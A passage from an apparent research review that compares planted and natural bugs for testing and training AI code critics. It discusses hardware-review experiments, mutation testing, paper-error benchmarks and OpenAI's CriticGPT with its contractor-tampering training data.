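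The average FeatAdd patch is 11 times as long as the average SWE-bench Verified patch. About half of its lines are documentation, but 207 are code, compared with 15 for BugInstruct and 9 for SWE-smith. Part of the gap exists because a SWE-bench patch is the human fix, while a FeatAdd patch is the entire change that introduced the bug, including the code that works. The human bugs in SWE-bench may also have arrived in large changes, but these figures don't measure the size of those changes.

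For a critic, the difference in size could matter more than the similarity in type. When someone plants a small bug, nearly every changed line is part of it, so a critic that can spot the edit has almost found the bug. Reviewing a FeatAdd patch is closer to reviewing a real pull request, because the critic has to find the fault among some 200 lines of new code, most of which may be fine.

The accidental bugs were the hardest to repair for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, but GPT-4o had more trouble with the BugInstruct bugs. Bugs planted on request can therefore be quite difficult, at least when the prompt specifies difficult bugs. Some of the difficulty of the FeatAdd patches probably comes from their size, since an agent has more code to search.

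The researchers also tested the bugs as training data for repair agents. Qwen3-32B solved 49.9% of SWE-bench Verified after training on about 5,600 successful repairs from R2E-Gym and SWE-smith. Further training on FeatAdd repairs raised this to 51.9%, while BugInstruct repairs left it unchanged. More repairs from R2E-Gym or SWE-smith raised it to 50.7% and 50.5%, respectively. The researchers present the FeatAdd result as a gain of two percentage points with half the data (1,200 accidental bugs against 2,300 deliberate ones), but their methods section describes additions of equal size.

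Either way, the advantage is small. Two points is about ten of the 500 test tasks, averaged over three runs. With a smaller model of 14 billion parameters, the same kind of training on FeatAdd repairs lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%.

Yang and colleagues provide some independent support for training on accidental bugs. Agents trained on bugs from good-faith rewrites solved 8.8% of the test tasks, more than agents trained on bugs planted on request, though the margins of error just overlap. Agents trained on rule-made bugs did about as well, so a bug doesn't have to be accidental to be useful. None of these experiments trained a critic.

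### Clustered and scattered errors

Bugs inserted by people could also be more varied than model errors. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared faulty programs written by models with faulty programs that people submitted to programming contests. It plotted each error as a point using principal component analysis, which condenses many measurements into a few. The model errors formed a tight cluster, while the human errors were scattered widely. In a related test, program checks built mainly from model output missed human bugs far more often than they missed model bugs.

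If people also scatter their errors when they plant them, many planted bugs will be of kinds that models rarely produce. Suppose there are 100 bug patterns, and five of them account for 80% of a model's errors. If contractors spread 1,000 planted bugs evenly over all 100 patterns, only 50 will belong to those five. A critic trained on this set would see every pattern but get little practice with the most common ones. Showing the contractors a sample of the model's errors might help, since even a small sample would reveal the common patterns.

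The plot warrants caution, partly because Ma and colleagues don't explain which features of the programs they measured. Their human errors came from contest entrants, presumably a great many, and work by many people would vary more than work by a few models even if each person were quite consistent. The entrants were also trying to write correct programs, and people who plant bugs may choose different kinds of errors.

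Other research is divided on whether models make distinctive errors. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites one study which found that code from OpenAI's early Codex model shared common mistakes with human code, and a later one that identified ten bug patterns that differ from those in human code. These findings are compatible, since models could make many human mistakes and some of their own. The clustering fits Kim, Garg and colleagues' finding that different models tend to choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions.

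### What the counts leave out

Counts of error types depend on how accurately the errors are sorted. Goyal and Durrett checked their sorting by having two people annotate the same 50 summaries. The two agreed on which passages were errors 74% of the time, and when both had marked a passage, they agreed on its category 84% of the time. In *BugPilot*, a model wrote the bug reports, created the categories and assigned the bugs to them, and the researchers describe no human check. Some of their published examples look misplaced. The improved colour contrast appears as a copying mistake, and a fault in how a library combines web addresses appears under the handling of files and other resources.

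Random misclassification moves bugs from common categories into rare ones, which makes different sets look more alike than they are. This matters for FeatAdd because the main evidence for its realism is that its mix of bug types resembles the human mix. FeatAdd's patches are also the longest, which may make them the hardest to classify, so some of its even spread could come from misclassification. Misclassification is a less likely explanation for the lopsided BugInstruct counts.

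Categories created by a model can also change with the sample. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) tested a set of model-built error categories by repeating the process with different settings. Other models produced similar common categories, but a smaller sample recovered only a moderate share of the original ones.

Combining counts from different studies is even harder. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that many classification schemes apply to a single study, benchmark or programming language, so the same underlying defect can have different names. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) extended an existing scheme to more languages and had to add a category for missing imports, a recurring error that the original scheme didn't cover.

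A program can sort errors more consistently if the categories are purely mechanical. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024) classified mutants by the element of code that each change introduced. Models most often introduced a fixed value, for example by replacing a comparison with "true", while the rule-based tool Major most often replaced a whole statement, for example with an empty one. Such counts are easy to reproduce, but they are little help in identifying what a programmer misunderstood. Arithmetic allows a stricter check. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* tested whether the planting method could produce the model's exact error.

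Counts of error types ignore context, even when every error is sorted correctly. A planted wrong condition and a natural one count the same, although one may break a test of the function that contains it and the other may cause a failure in a distant part of the program. *SWE-Hub* (2026) notes that small planted edits tend to cause failures close to the edit, while real failures often come from interactions between modules. Comparing whole patches can capture some of this context. In *WitnessGym*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted bugs in Java projects, and two models had difficulty telling them apart from historical bug patches in a blind comparison.

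Bugs that look alike can still differ in how hard they are to notice. Mahmud had twelve models review the same 42 hardware designs, containing either a bug that a model had made or a planted bug (a mutant). The reviewers missed the model's bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the mutant in 9.

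## The same reviewers tested on planted and natural errors

Researchers can compare how hard planted and natural errors are to find by giving both to the same reviewers, ideally in the same tasks, so that differences in reviewer skill or task don't explain the result. Mahmud's hardware study comes closest to this design.

### Hardware bugs on matched designs

The study uses short modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each of the 42 designs has a written specification and three versions of the code:

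- a correct reference
- a version with a natural bug, which a Qwen2.5-Coder model made while trying to meet the specification
- a mutant of the reference, for example with "equal" turned into "not equal"

The reference version passed its tests in simulation, and the other two versions failed. Twelve reviewers, including Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, saw the specification with one version at a time. They had to judge whether the code was correct or buggy without running it.

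| | Test with natural bugs | Test with mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Missed bugs | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| False alarms on the correct references | 111 of 504 (22.0%) | 104 of 504 (20.6%) |

The bottom row covers the same 42 correct modules in both columns, so the difference of seven false alarms gives a rough idea of how much the verdicts vary when the code doesn't change. The difference in missed bugs is larger, at 19.

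Recall was 98.2% for mutants and 94.4% for natural bugs, so the miss rate was about three times as high for natural bugs (5.6% versus 1.8%). A team that used mutants to estimate how many faulty designs would get through review would predict only about a third of the true number, even though its estimate of recall was only four points too high.

Mahmud tested the difference with McNemar's test, which is meant for paired results. Each reviewer gave two verdicts per design, one on the natural bug and one on the mutant. The test leaves out pairs in which the reviewer caught both bugs or missed both, because those pairs don't show which bug was harder to catch. If the two kinds of bug were equally hard, the remaining pairs should split about evenly, like coin tosses. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers missed both bugs in four pairs. Then they would have missed only the natural bug in 24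 pairs and only the mutant in 5. Tossing a fair coin 29 times would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 1,800 tries. The probability in the actual test was also below one in 1,000.

The coin comparison overstates the certainty because it treats the 504 pairs as independent. The pairs come from only 42 designs, each judged 12 times, and several reviewers will probably miss the same subtle bug. A handful of such bugs could account for most of the 28 misses. Also, two of the twelve reviewers are the same model, Claude Haiku 5.5, with and without extended thinking.

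The gap remains without Llama 3.3 70B, which accounted for 9 of the 28 natural misses and 4 of the 9 mutant misses. The other reviewers missed 19 natural bugs and 5 mutants in 462 reviews of each. Ten of all twelve reviewers missed more natural bugs than mutants. GPT-4.1 missed one of each, and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed one mutant and no natural bugs.

It is less clear whether the gap holds for the best reviewers. Together, the four most accurate missed four natural bugs in 168 reviews and one mutant in another 168, which is too few misses to tell. No reviewer's accuracy differed significantly between the two tests after Mahmud corrected for twelve comparisons. The strongest evidence of a difference came from o4-mini, which gave nine wrong verdicts in the test with natural bugs and three in the test with mutants. But half of that improvement came from the correct modules, which were identical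 in both tests.

Some reviewers also have low miss rates because they reject many modules, including correct ones. GPT-4.1 mini rejected 23 of the 42 correct modules, and a reviewer like that will reject many buggy modules without having found the bug. Mahmud therefore had other models, with a human check, judge the reviewers' explanations of bugs in the full collection of 114 designs. Overall, 94% of the correct "buggy" verdicts came with an explanation that named the real defect, but Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the bugs and correctly explained only 41%. This audit did not cover the mutants, so the gap between mutants and natural bugs could be larger or smaller if only correctly explained bugs were counted.

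### What the matching leaves open

The matched design holds the task fixed but not the surrounding code. A mutant is a correct solution with one small change, while the natural bug is in a module that Qwen2.5-Coder wrote from scratch. The correct solutions come from VerilogEval, a public test collection, and Mahmud acknowledges that they may have been in the reviewers' training data. A reviewer that has memorized a solution could spot the mutant by its difference from that text, without working out what the circuit does. Planting the mutants in modules that Qwen2.5-Coder got right could help distinguish recall from analysis of the circuit.

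The choice of planting rule may matter too. In the full set of 50 mutants, reviewers missed ten bugs in 600 reviews, and six of the ten came from a rule that swaps the two outcomes of a conditional expression. Reviewers missed the bug in 5.0% of reviews of those mutants, close to the rate for natural bugs. They missed none of the bugs made by replacing one logical operator with another. Each rule covers only about ten designs, so the evidence is weak, but testers might close much of the gap between planted and natural bugs by using more of the hard mutants.

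The natural bugs also come from an old and fairly weak generator, and the modules have at most 134 lines, so the threefold gap may not apply to bugs that a current model makes in a large project.

### Natural bugs that turned out to be correct code

The original collection had 120 designs, each with a module that failed its tests. In six of them, the module did the same thing as the reference and failed only because of how the simulator works. Three of these had identical logic to the reference but included an explicit delay, so the output lagged slightly behind the clock in the test. Another disagreed with the reference in two of 100 checks because of an event at the very start of the simulation. All twelve reviewers rightly called that module correct.

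These six modules accounted for 59 of the 118 apparent misses in the original collection. They also made bugs from a fine-tuned version of the generator seem unusually hard to catch, with most reviewers missing 30% to 50% of them. All those misses came from the three modules with delays. Nine of the twelve reviewers missed none of the seven remaining bugs from that generator.

Mahmud removed the six mislabelled modules before comparing natural bugs with mutants. Two of them would otherwise have entered the comparison, because their designs also had a mutant. On average, about ten of the twelve reviewers accepted each mislabelled module, so including those two would have added around 20 misses. This would have raised the natural miss rate from 5.6% to about 9% without changing the rate for mutants.

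Mislabelled natural errors therefore tend to exaggerate the gap. Mutants are less likely to be mislabelled, because the tester starts with code that passes and deliberately changes its logic. If the changed code fails, the change almost certainly caused the failure. Mahmud hand-checked only the modules that disagreed with the reference in few places, and any mislabelled modules that remain would make natural bugs look harder than they are.

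### Which reviewer is better?

Planted errors that are too easy could still be good enough for choosing between critics if the better critic also scores higher on them. In the hardware study, the twelve reviewers ranked in nearly the same order on both tests, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. But both tests use the same correct modules for half of each score, and most of the wrong verdicts were false alarms on those modules. Llama 3.3 70B missed the most bugs on both tests, and the other eleven reviewers missed too few to rank.

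*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023), an older study of machine translation, found a clear reversal. It covered two serious faults in translations, hallucinations (content unrelated to the source sentence) and omissions. The natural errors came from NLLB-200, Meta's translation model, working normally in 18 language directions. To induce more errors, the researchers damaged the same model by multiplying by 0.3 the output of the layers through which the translation draws on the source sentence. The damaged model relied less on the source but still produced fluent text. Annotators followed the same protocol for both sets.

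The researchers then tested eight automatic detectors. Each score below is roughly the share of pairs in which the detector gave the worse score to the more serious error, so guessing would score 0.50. The table shows five of the results:

| Fault | Detector and what it uses | Natural errors | Induced errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Seq-Logprob: how probable the model found its own translation | 0.79 | 0.72 |
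| Hallucination | LaBSE: similarity in meaning between source and translation | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Hallucination | ALTI: how much the source contributed to the translation | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Omission | ALTIᵀ: how much of the source the model used | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Omission | XNLI: whether source and translation imply each other | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Seq-Logprob was the best of the eight detectors on natural hallucinations but only fourth on induced ones, where ALTI came first. For omissions, ALTIᵀ fell from first to third. Five detectors did better on induced hallucinations than on natural ones, and three did worse.

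Different frequencies don't explain the reversal. Dale and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal numbers of each type of error from each text source and language direction. ALTI still scored higher than Seq-Logprob on induced hallucinations (0.83 to 0.76) and lower on natural ones (0.77 to 0.81).

A likely explanation is how the researchers induced the errors. ALTI estimates how much the source contributed, and the damage directly reduced that contribution, so ALTI may have partly detected the damage instead of the resulting error. The researchers also chose the value 0.3 so that the damaged model's translations had the same average probability as reference translations, which removed some of the signal Seq-Logprob relies on.

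The choice of natural errors was also biased. NLLB-200 rarely makes such serious errors, so Dale and colleagues chose many of the translations because existing detectors, including most of those in the test, had scored them badly. Errors that all those detectors missed were less likely to be selected. The study is also from 2023, and the detectors most affected use the translation model's internals. A critic that reads only finished text can't observe the damage directly, although the scores for LaBSE and XNLI also changed.

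In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) planted errors in software agents' plans and found that AI reviewers caught more of them when reading several steps at once, but also rejected more sound plans. The main reviewer caught 11 to 13 percentage points more planted errors when it read three steps instead of one. The gains were similar on two collections of natural errors, at 9.7 and 7.1 points, but the collections had only 31 and 99 usable errors, and both 95% confidence intervals included zero. Longer stretches of natural work didn't fit the experiment because later steps depended on results that the reviewer couldn't see.

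### Mutants and human faults in software testing

Software testers faced a version of this question long before AI critics existed. They judge a test suite, the collection of checks that programmers run on their code, by how many mutants (copies of the code with planted errors) it catches. They assume that a suite that catches more mutants will also catch more real faults.

In *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, Just and colleagues examined 357 faults that human programmers had made and later fixed in five Java programs. They generated 230,000 mutants of the corrected code. For each fault, they compared two versions of the programmers' own test suite, one with the test that exposed the fault and one without it. If mutants are good substitutes, that test should also catch at least one mutant that the rest of the suite missed. A real fault that meets this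 condition is said to be coupled to a mutant.

This held for 73% of the faults. The researchers examined the other 95 by hand. For 32 of them, a stronger or additional planting rule could have produced a suitable mutant, for example by swapping two arguments of the same type. For the other 63, about 17% of all faults, they saw no workable rule. The programmer had usually chosen a wrong or oversimplified algorithm, which no small edit to the corrected version would recreate. One subtler case was a check that two numbers multiply to zero, which can wrongly succeed when the product is too large or too small for the computer to represent.

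The 73% figure partly reflects which lines of code the tests ran. A test that runs some code for the first time will catch many mutants there, whatever fault it was written for. When the extra test ran new code, it caught more mutants 94% of the time, with an average gain of 28. When it ran no new code, it caught more only 59% of the time, with an average gain of two. But Just and colleagues also generated some 35,000 test suites automatically and compared those that found a given fault with those that didn't. For 182 of 194 faults, the successful suites caught significantly more mutants, even when the comparison included only code that both suites ran.

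Other studies have been less favourable. According to Just and colleagues, Namin and Kakarla repeated the experiment by Andrews and colleagues on the one program that had real faults. They used a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between catching mutants and catching real faults.

*How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* used a stricter standard, based on how many tests fail and why. It compared 144 real faults with 32,002 mutants. About 51% of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant, but only 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a fault. The second number matters more for a training set, because about 90% of the mutants in a random sample would not behave much like a real fault.

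Mutants may also be spread more evenly through a program than real faults are, which could affect methods for deciding which tests to run first, according to *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018). The paper also cites a study by Patterson and colleagues, who concluded that mutants may not be an effective substitute for real faults in test prioritization.

Researchers still use mutants, with similar reservations. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) accepts them as valid in many settings but warns that standard rules may produce too many simple arithmetic and logic bugs and too few faults in algorithms and data structures. For programs that build and train neural networks, *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that nobody had systematically studied whether mutants resemble real faults.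 Real faults in these programs are hard to use, and one earlier team could reproduce only 52% of those in curated collections.

These results apply only indirectly to AI critics, because a test suite runs the code and a critic usually reads it. If someone changes a tax rate from 0.19 to 0.16, a test that compares the final bill with the right amount will fail, but a reader who doesn't know the rate will see nothing wrong. Conversely, an expert reader may easily spot a wrong algorithm that gives correct results on every input the tests use. So even a perfect match between mutants and real faults in testing wouldn't show that the two are equally hard for a critic to find.

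### Errors in scientific papers

Research on AI reviewers of scientific papers has used both planted and natural errors, but mostly in separate collections. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to plant errors in machine learning papers accepted at the 2025 ICML conference. The models identified a paper's main claims, then altered the text so that a claim no longer held. The final set has 713 altered papers, each with one planted error, drawn from a pool of 623 originals, so some papers appear twice, once altered by each model. A reviewer could return up to ten passages and got credit if any of them matched the error. GPT-5 found the most errors, 39.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found the fewest of the five models tested, 19.8%. Newer models may do much better.

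SPOT, a collection that Son and colleagues published in 2025, contains natural errors made by human scientists. According to Xi and colleagues, it has 91 errors in 83 papers, drawn from withdrawn preprints and from PubPeer, a website where readers discuss problems in published work. People had to identify and label each error, which limited its size.

A difference between a model's scores on the two collections may not be due to planting, because the difficulty of the FLAWS errors depends heavily on how the researchers filtered them. GPT-5 originally produced 9,154 errors. The researchers discarded most of them because a fresh copy of the model judged them too easy. They then asked GPT-5 to find the remaining errors, and discarded the more than half that it found. Only 7% of the original errors were left after these steps, compared with 39% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

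Without the filters, scores would presumably have been much higher, but the errors would have been just as artificial. The filters may also have affected the ranking, because Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied 448 of the 713 errors and had already missed each of those once. However, Xi and colleagues also calculated a score adjusted for confounding factors, and it ranked the five models in the same order.

Collections of natural errors are biased toward easier errors because they lack the ones nobody noticed, while *FLAWS* lacks the easiest planted errors. A reviewer could therefore score lower on planted errors even if typical natural errors were harder to find.

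The papers also differ. *FLAWS* uses recent, peer-reviewed papers from a single field, partly to reduce the chance that the originals were in a model's training data. A withdrawn paper may be older, and the training data could include a description of its flaw. Preprints haven't always gone through peer review, so they may contain other errors that nobody recorded, and a reviewer that reports one would appear to be wrong. Withdrawal notices often don't specify the error.

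Two studies could also get different scores on the same errors because they gave the reviewer different instructions. Xi and colleagues cite an experiment in which Liu and Shah planted one error in each of 13 papers. GPT-4 did poorly when they asked it to review a paper but better when they asked it specifically to look for errors.

A fair comparison would copy the matched design from the hardware study. Researchers could take papers whose authors later published a correction, and plant a different error of similar importance in the corrected version. The same reviewer would see the original, the corrected version and the version with the planted error separately, with identical instructions. This design would still miss natural errors that nobody has noticed, but it would remove differences in field, length and writing.

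## A code critic trained on bugs inserted by contractors

The reviewers in the matched hardware study were ordinary chat models with no training on either kind of error. In June 2024, OpenAI presented CriticGPT, a critic trained largely on bugs that contractors had inserted into ChatGPT's code. McAleese and colleagues tested it on both inserted bugs and bugs ChatGPT had made by itself. CriticGPT belonged to the GPT-4 family, so its scores are now only of historical interest, but the study is still one of the most direct tests of whether training on planted bugs helps a critic find natural ones.

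### How contractors made the training data

The raw material was questions and answers from ChatGPT's own training pipeline. McAleese and colleagues kept answers in which at least half the lines were Python, and discarded everything but the largest block of code. They then paid contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python, to carry out a procedure they called tampering:

1. Edit the code so that it contains a subtle bug. In one illustration, ChatGPT's function creates several separate empty lists, and the contractor changes it to create one list and repeat it. The output looks the same, but adding an item to one list now adds it to all of them.
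2. Describe the bug, as if reviewing somebody else's code.
3. Run an existing critic on the edited code three times. If it catches the bug every time, make the bug harder.
4. Rank four critiques of the edited code. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth consists of the contractor's own description.

The third step favours bugs that the critic finds hard. If a critic catches a bug with probability r on each try, the bug passes the check with probability 1 − r³. A bug that the critic catches 90% of the time would pass about 27% of the time, and one it catches half the time would pass about 88% of the time. OpenAI didn't enforce the rule strictly, but the bugs became noticeably harder for both the critics and the research team to find. The company also twice replaced the critic used for the check, so much of the later data targeted the weaknesses of an early CriticGPT. This partly answers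 the objection that planted errors waste training on bugs a critic can already catch.

In the fourth step, contractors also scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several points, including whether it mentioned the inserted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, and whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems. Contractors tended to overrate their own descriptions, though they sometimes preferred a model's critique. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and reinforcement learning then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

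The training data included about 7,300 tampered answers and 5,700 unmodified ones, estimated by dividing the published token totals by the average lengths. That is a smaller majority than the "large majority" McAleese and colleagues mention. Some of the unmodified answers must have contained natural errors, although they came without a description of any bug. The reward model was also trained on as much ordinary ChatGPT data as the computing budget allowed. Any success on natural bugs therefore can't be credited to the inserted ones alone.

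The finished system searches through possible critiques each time it is used. It forces the critic to start a comment by quoting a passage of the code, samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and repeats this for four rounds. It then picks the one of the 28 critiques with the highest sum of reward score and an adjustment for the number of passages quoted. Changing that adjustment makes critiques longer or shorter. With the usual setting, they contained about four comments each.

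### Two sets of known bugs

McAleese and colleagues tested the critic on two collections. Human Inserted Bugs was a part of the tampered data they had kept out of training. Human Detected Bugs contained programming tasks where an earlier rater had given ChatGPT's answer a low score and pointed out a clear problem. Both came with written descriptions of the bugs, which contractors could see when they judged critiques.

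The inserted bugs were more severe on average than the detected bugs and harder for people to find. The measure of difficulty was how often contractors rated a human-written critique as comprehensive, meaning that it missed no clear and severe problem. They gave that rating more often with the detected bugs. The way OpenAI assembled the two sets could explain the whole difference, since it tried to filter out inserted bugs that a critic always caught, while a person had already caught every detected bug.

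A third example, from neither set, is a natural bug that CriticGPT found. GPT-4 was asked for a function that opens only files inside a folder called "/safedir", and it wrote code that checked whether the file's path began with those characters. A file in a folder named "/safedir2" would pass the check. CriticGPT pointed this out and suggested a safer comparison, but it also overstated how serious other issues in the code were.

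### Results on ChatGPT's own bugs

On inserted bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more of these bugs than people did. The contractors who wrote the human critiques took a median of about 50 minutes per example and could run the code. They made fewer comments per critique than the models did, and sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge of a Python library.

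The advantage was smaller on ChatGPT's own bugs, but it didn't disappear:

| Comparison on Human Detected Bugs | First one preferred | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| A person helped by CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

A 69% interval covers only about one standard error on each side. The more common 95% interval would be nearly twice as wide, roughly 58% to 67% for the first row, and CriticGPT would still be clearly ahead.

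The fall from over 80% to 63% doesn't measure how much skill the critic lost on natural bugs, because the human critiques it competed against were also better on the detected bugs. The 63% preference also doesn't mean that CriticGPT found more bugs, because contractors based their overall rating partly on accuracy, brevity and style. According to OpenAI, CriticGPT beat ChatGPT on natural bugs partly because it produced fewer nitpicks and invented fewer problems.

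The comparison with ChatGPT is harder to interpret because only CriticGPT used the search, and critiques with more comments are more likely to include any particular bug. When McAleese and colleagues tried ChatGPT with the same search, its critiques became more comprehensive but never reached CriticGPT's precision, so the search doesn't explain all of CriticGPT's advantage. The search also relies on a reward model that learned largely from tampered code, so a gain from the search could itself be a form of transfer from inserted bugs to natural ones.

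A cleaner comparison uses CriticGPT without search. The production version of ChatGPT had received much more training than CriticGPT, so McAleese and colleagues trained another version on a subset of ChatGPT's data, with a training length and settings closer to CriticGPT's. They even chose the version of this baseline that caught the most inserted bugs in validation. CriticGPT still had higher precision and recall than the baseline on the detected bugs. This is good evidence that the critique data helped with natural errors. But the baseline had learned from ordinary assistant tasks, so the result can't separate the effect of inserted bugs from the effect of practice at writing critiques.

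### Training without tampered code

To test whether tampering mattered, McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on rankings of critiques of unmodified code. These critics did much worse on both test sets, including the one of ChatGPT's own bugs. Taken at face value, this means training on inserted bugs prepared critics for natural bugs better than training on unmodified model output did.

The evidence has some weaknesses. GPT-4 did the grading, using a procedure modelled on the human evaluation, and McAleese and colleagues published no human ratings for these critics. An automatic grader could share blind spots with the critics it grades, though that seems unlikely to explain a gap they called severe. They also don't state whether the two kinds of critic trained on equal amounts of data. Removing the tampered answers without replacing them would have cut the number of examples by more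 than half.

A bigger problem is that the experiment changed two things at once, because the tampered code came with a description of a known bug and the unmodified code didn't. McAleese and colleagues suspected that the missing descriptions explained the result, since contractors agreed less about which critique was better without them, and the reward model then learned from noisier rankings. Later experience at OpenAI makes this plausible. Trębacz, who wrote a report with colleagues on the company's newer code reviewer, said in a talk about it that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they weren't responsible for. She had also dismissed comments on her own code, then found after an hour's work that the reviewer was right.

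OpenAI did not compare its critic with one trained on natural bugs that had equally good descriptions. It had some suitable examples, since the Human Detected Bugs came with descriptions, but used them for testing. Without that comparison, the experiment is stronger evidence for training on described bugs than for training on planted ones.

### Answers that a person had called flawless

People had already noticed every bug in the detected set, so success on that set doesn't show that CriticGPT could find errors that people miss. In an experiment that came closer to testing this, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT, without search, on a large sample of ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had marked "flawless". If it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially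 lowered the answer's rating. When second raters examined "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

Most of these answers didn't contain code, so their errors were quite unlike the ones contractors had inserted. The result suggests that the critic had learned, or kept, some general ability to find faults.

However, the two percentages have different denominators, because the 24% applies only to answers that CriticGPT flagged. If it had flagged a quarter of all answers, its confirmed problems would be 6% of the total, the same share that the unaided raters found. The published results don't include the share it flagged, but they do show that contractors downgraded a flagged answer about four times as often as second raters downgraded an answer without help.

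Some of that difference may come from persuasion. A contractor who reads a confident but mistaken critique may lower the rating of a sound answer, a risk McAleese and colleagues raise. Having other contractors rate the same flagged answers without the critiques could have helped measure this, although those contractors would also have missed some real errors. Since ordinary ChatGPT wasn't tested as a critic in the same way, we can't tell how much of the ability came from training on tampered code.

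### Errors the critic learned to leave out

For most of the project, OpenAI judged its critics mainly by how many inserted bugs they caught. McAleese and colleagues later checked whether critics that scored well on this measure also wrote comprehensive critiques of natural bugs. CriticGPT without search had a larger advantage over ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on detected natural ones. It had learned to leave out of its critiques many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs.

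This frequency mismatch is more serious than the one described earlier, because the mix of training bugs apparently lowered the critic's recall on the underrepresented types. Suppose missing input checks made up 1% of inserted bugs but 15% of natural ones. A critic that stopped mentioning them would lose at most one percentage point of recall in training, and it would gain if raters often dismissed such comments as nitpicks. On real code, it could lose up to 15 points. Adjusting the test results for the natural frequencies would reveal this loss but wouldn't restore the critic's recall.

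McAleese and colleagues don't list the omitted types, so it is unclear how many were serious. They found that the critic without search could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT on natural bugs. They attributed this to the critic's caution, since it made fewer but more accurate comments, and to its being trained with less compute. Search made critiques more comprehensive on both test sets, but when it produced longer critiques, they contained more spurious complaints. The critic could evidently still produce some of the comments its training had discouraged.

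They also acknowledge that the distribution of inserted bugs is "quite different" from that of natural model errors. They suggest training models to do the tampering, because subtly wrong code written by a model would probably be closer to what an assistant normally produces.

### Competition programs

The least encouraging result for CriticGPT comes from natural bugs that a test suite found without a person having to notice them first. McAleese and colleagues had ChatGPT attempt difficult programming-contest problems many times, until they had pairs of solutions to the same problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which was correct and couldn't run the code. Some also saw a model's critique of each solution.

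The critiques made no significant difference, and the critics couldn't spot the bugs. This set avoids the bias towards errors that people have already caught, so the failure deserves some weight. But the problems had to be hard enough to challenge the contractors, and OpenAI used far more computing to find the solutions than to criticise them. OpenAI also used an early critic without the search, and sampled only one critique per solution. The task differed from ordinary review too, because a critique of the correct solution could mislead the contractor as easily as a critique of the wrong one could help.

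Nobody tested the critic on bugs inserted into passing solutions to the same problems. If it had caught those bugs but missed the natural ones, that would point to a difference between planted and natural errors, whereas missing both would mean the programs were too hard for it.

### Later critics trained on natural errors

In June 2024, OpenAI was starting to build critics like CriticGPT into its process for rating answers. By December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues described CriticGPT as research that was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Its successor can read a whole code base and run programs, but they don't say whether its training included inserted bugs.

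The successor found known issues in human-written code more often than in code by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its recall on Codex's code also fell faster when the researchers gave it less time to think. The successor and Codex use the same underlying model, so a tendency to miss the same errors could explain the difference. But the known issues came from an earlier AI reviewer's comments that people had confirmed, and the two sets may have differed in difficulty. The gap was modest in everyday use. Authors changed their code after 53% of the comments on human pull requests, compared with the 46% reported earlier for pull requests written entirely by Codex.

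Other developers have trained critics without inserting bugs. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a critic when its feedback helped a fixed generator write a correct program. This needed no human ratings, and the critic also improved the work of generators stronger than the one it was trained with. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trained small critics on runs by two coding agents, then used them to guide six agents through real software repairs. All six solved more tasks with a trained critic than with an untrained one or none.

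These results show that critics can learn from ordinary model output when something reliable, such as a set of tests, indicates whether their advice was useful. This fits the suspicion that the critics in OpenAI's experiment without tampered code struggled because of poor labels, not because natural errors are bad training material. Tampering may still be necessary, because McAleese and colleagues wanted a method for open-ended tasks that no test can grade. The later studies also measured whether the critic's advice led to correct programs, and general advice can sometimes do that without identifying the bug.

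Even natural training bugs have to suit the code that the critic will review. Cognition and Applied Compute trained their bug detector, SWE-check, on commits that had introduced bugs into public code bases, according to Applied Compute's *Unlocking Real-Time Bug Detection at Cognition* (2026). Humans presumably wrote most of that code. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compares the detector with Claude Opus 4.6 by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Training eliminated a gap of 0.09 on unseen bugs from the same collection, but only reduced the gap from 0.49 to 0.29 on bugs from Cognition's own code base.

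Training on one set of natural bugs clearly helped with another. Measured against Opus's fixed score, the detector gained 0.20 on Cognition's bugs and only 0.09 on the familiar kind. A large gap remained on Cognition's bugs because the detector had started much further behind there. Feng and colleagues also found that early versions flagged many harmless changes when their own staff used them, so they gave precision more weight.

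### A related test with repair models

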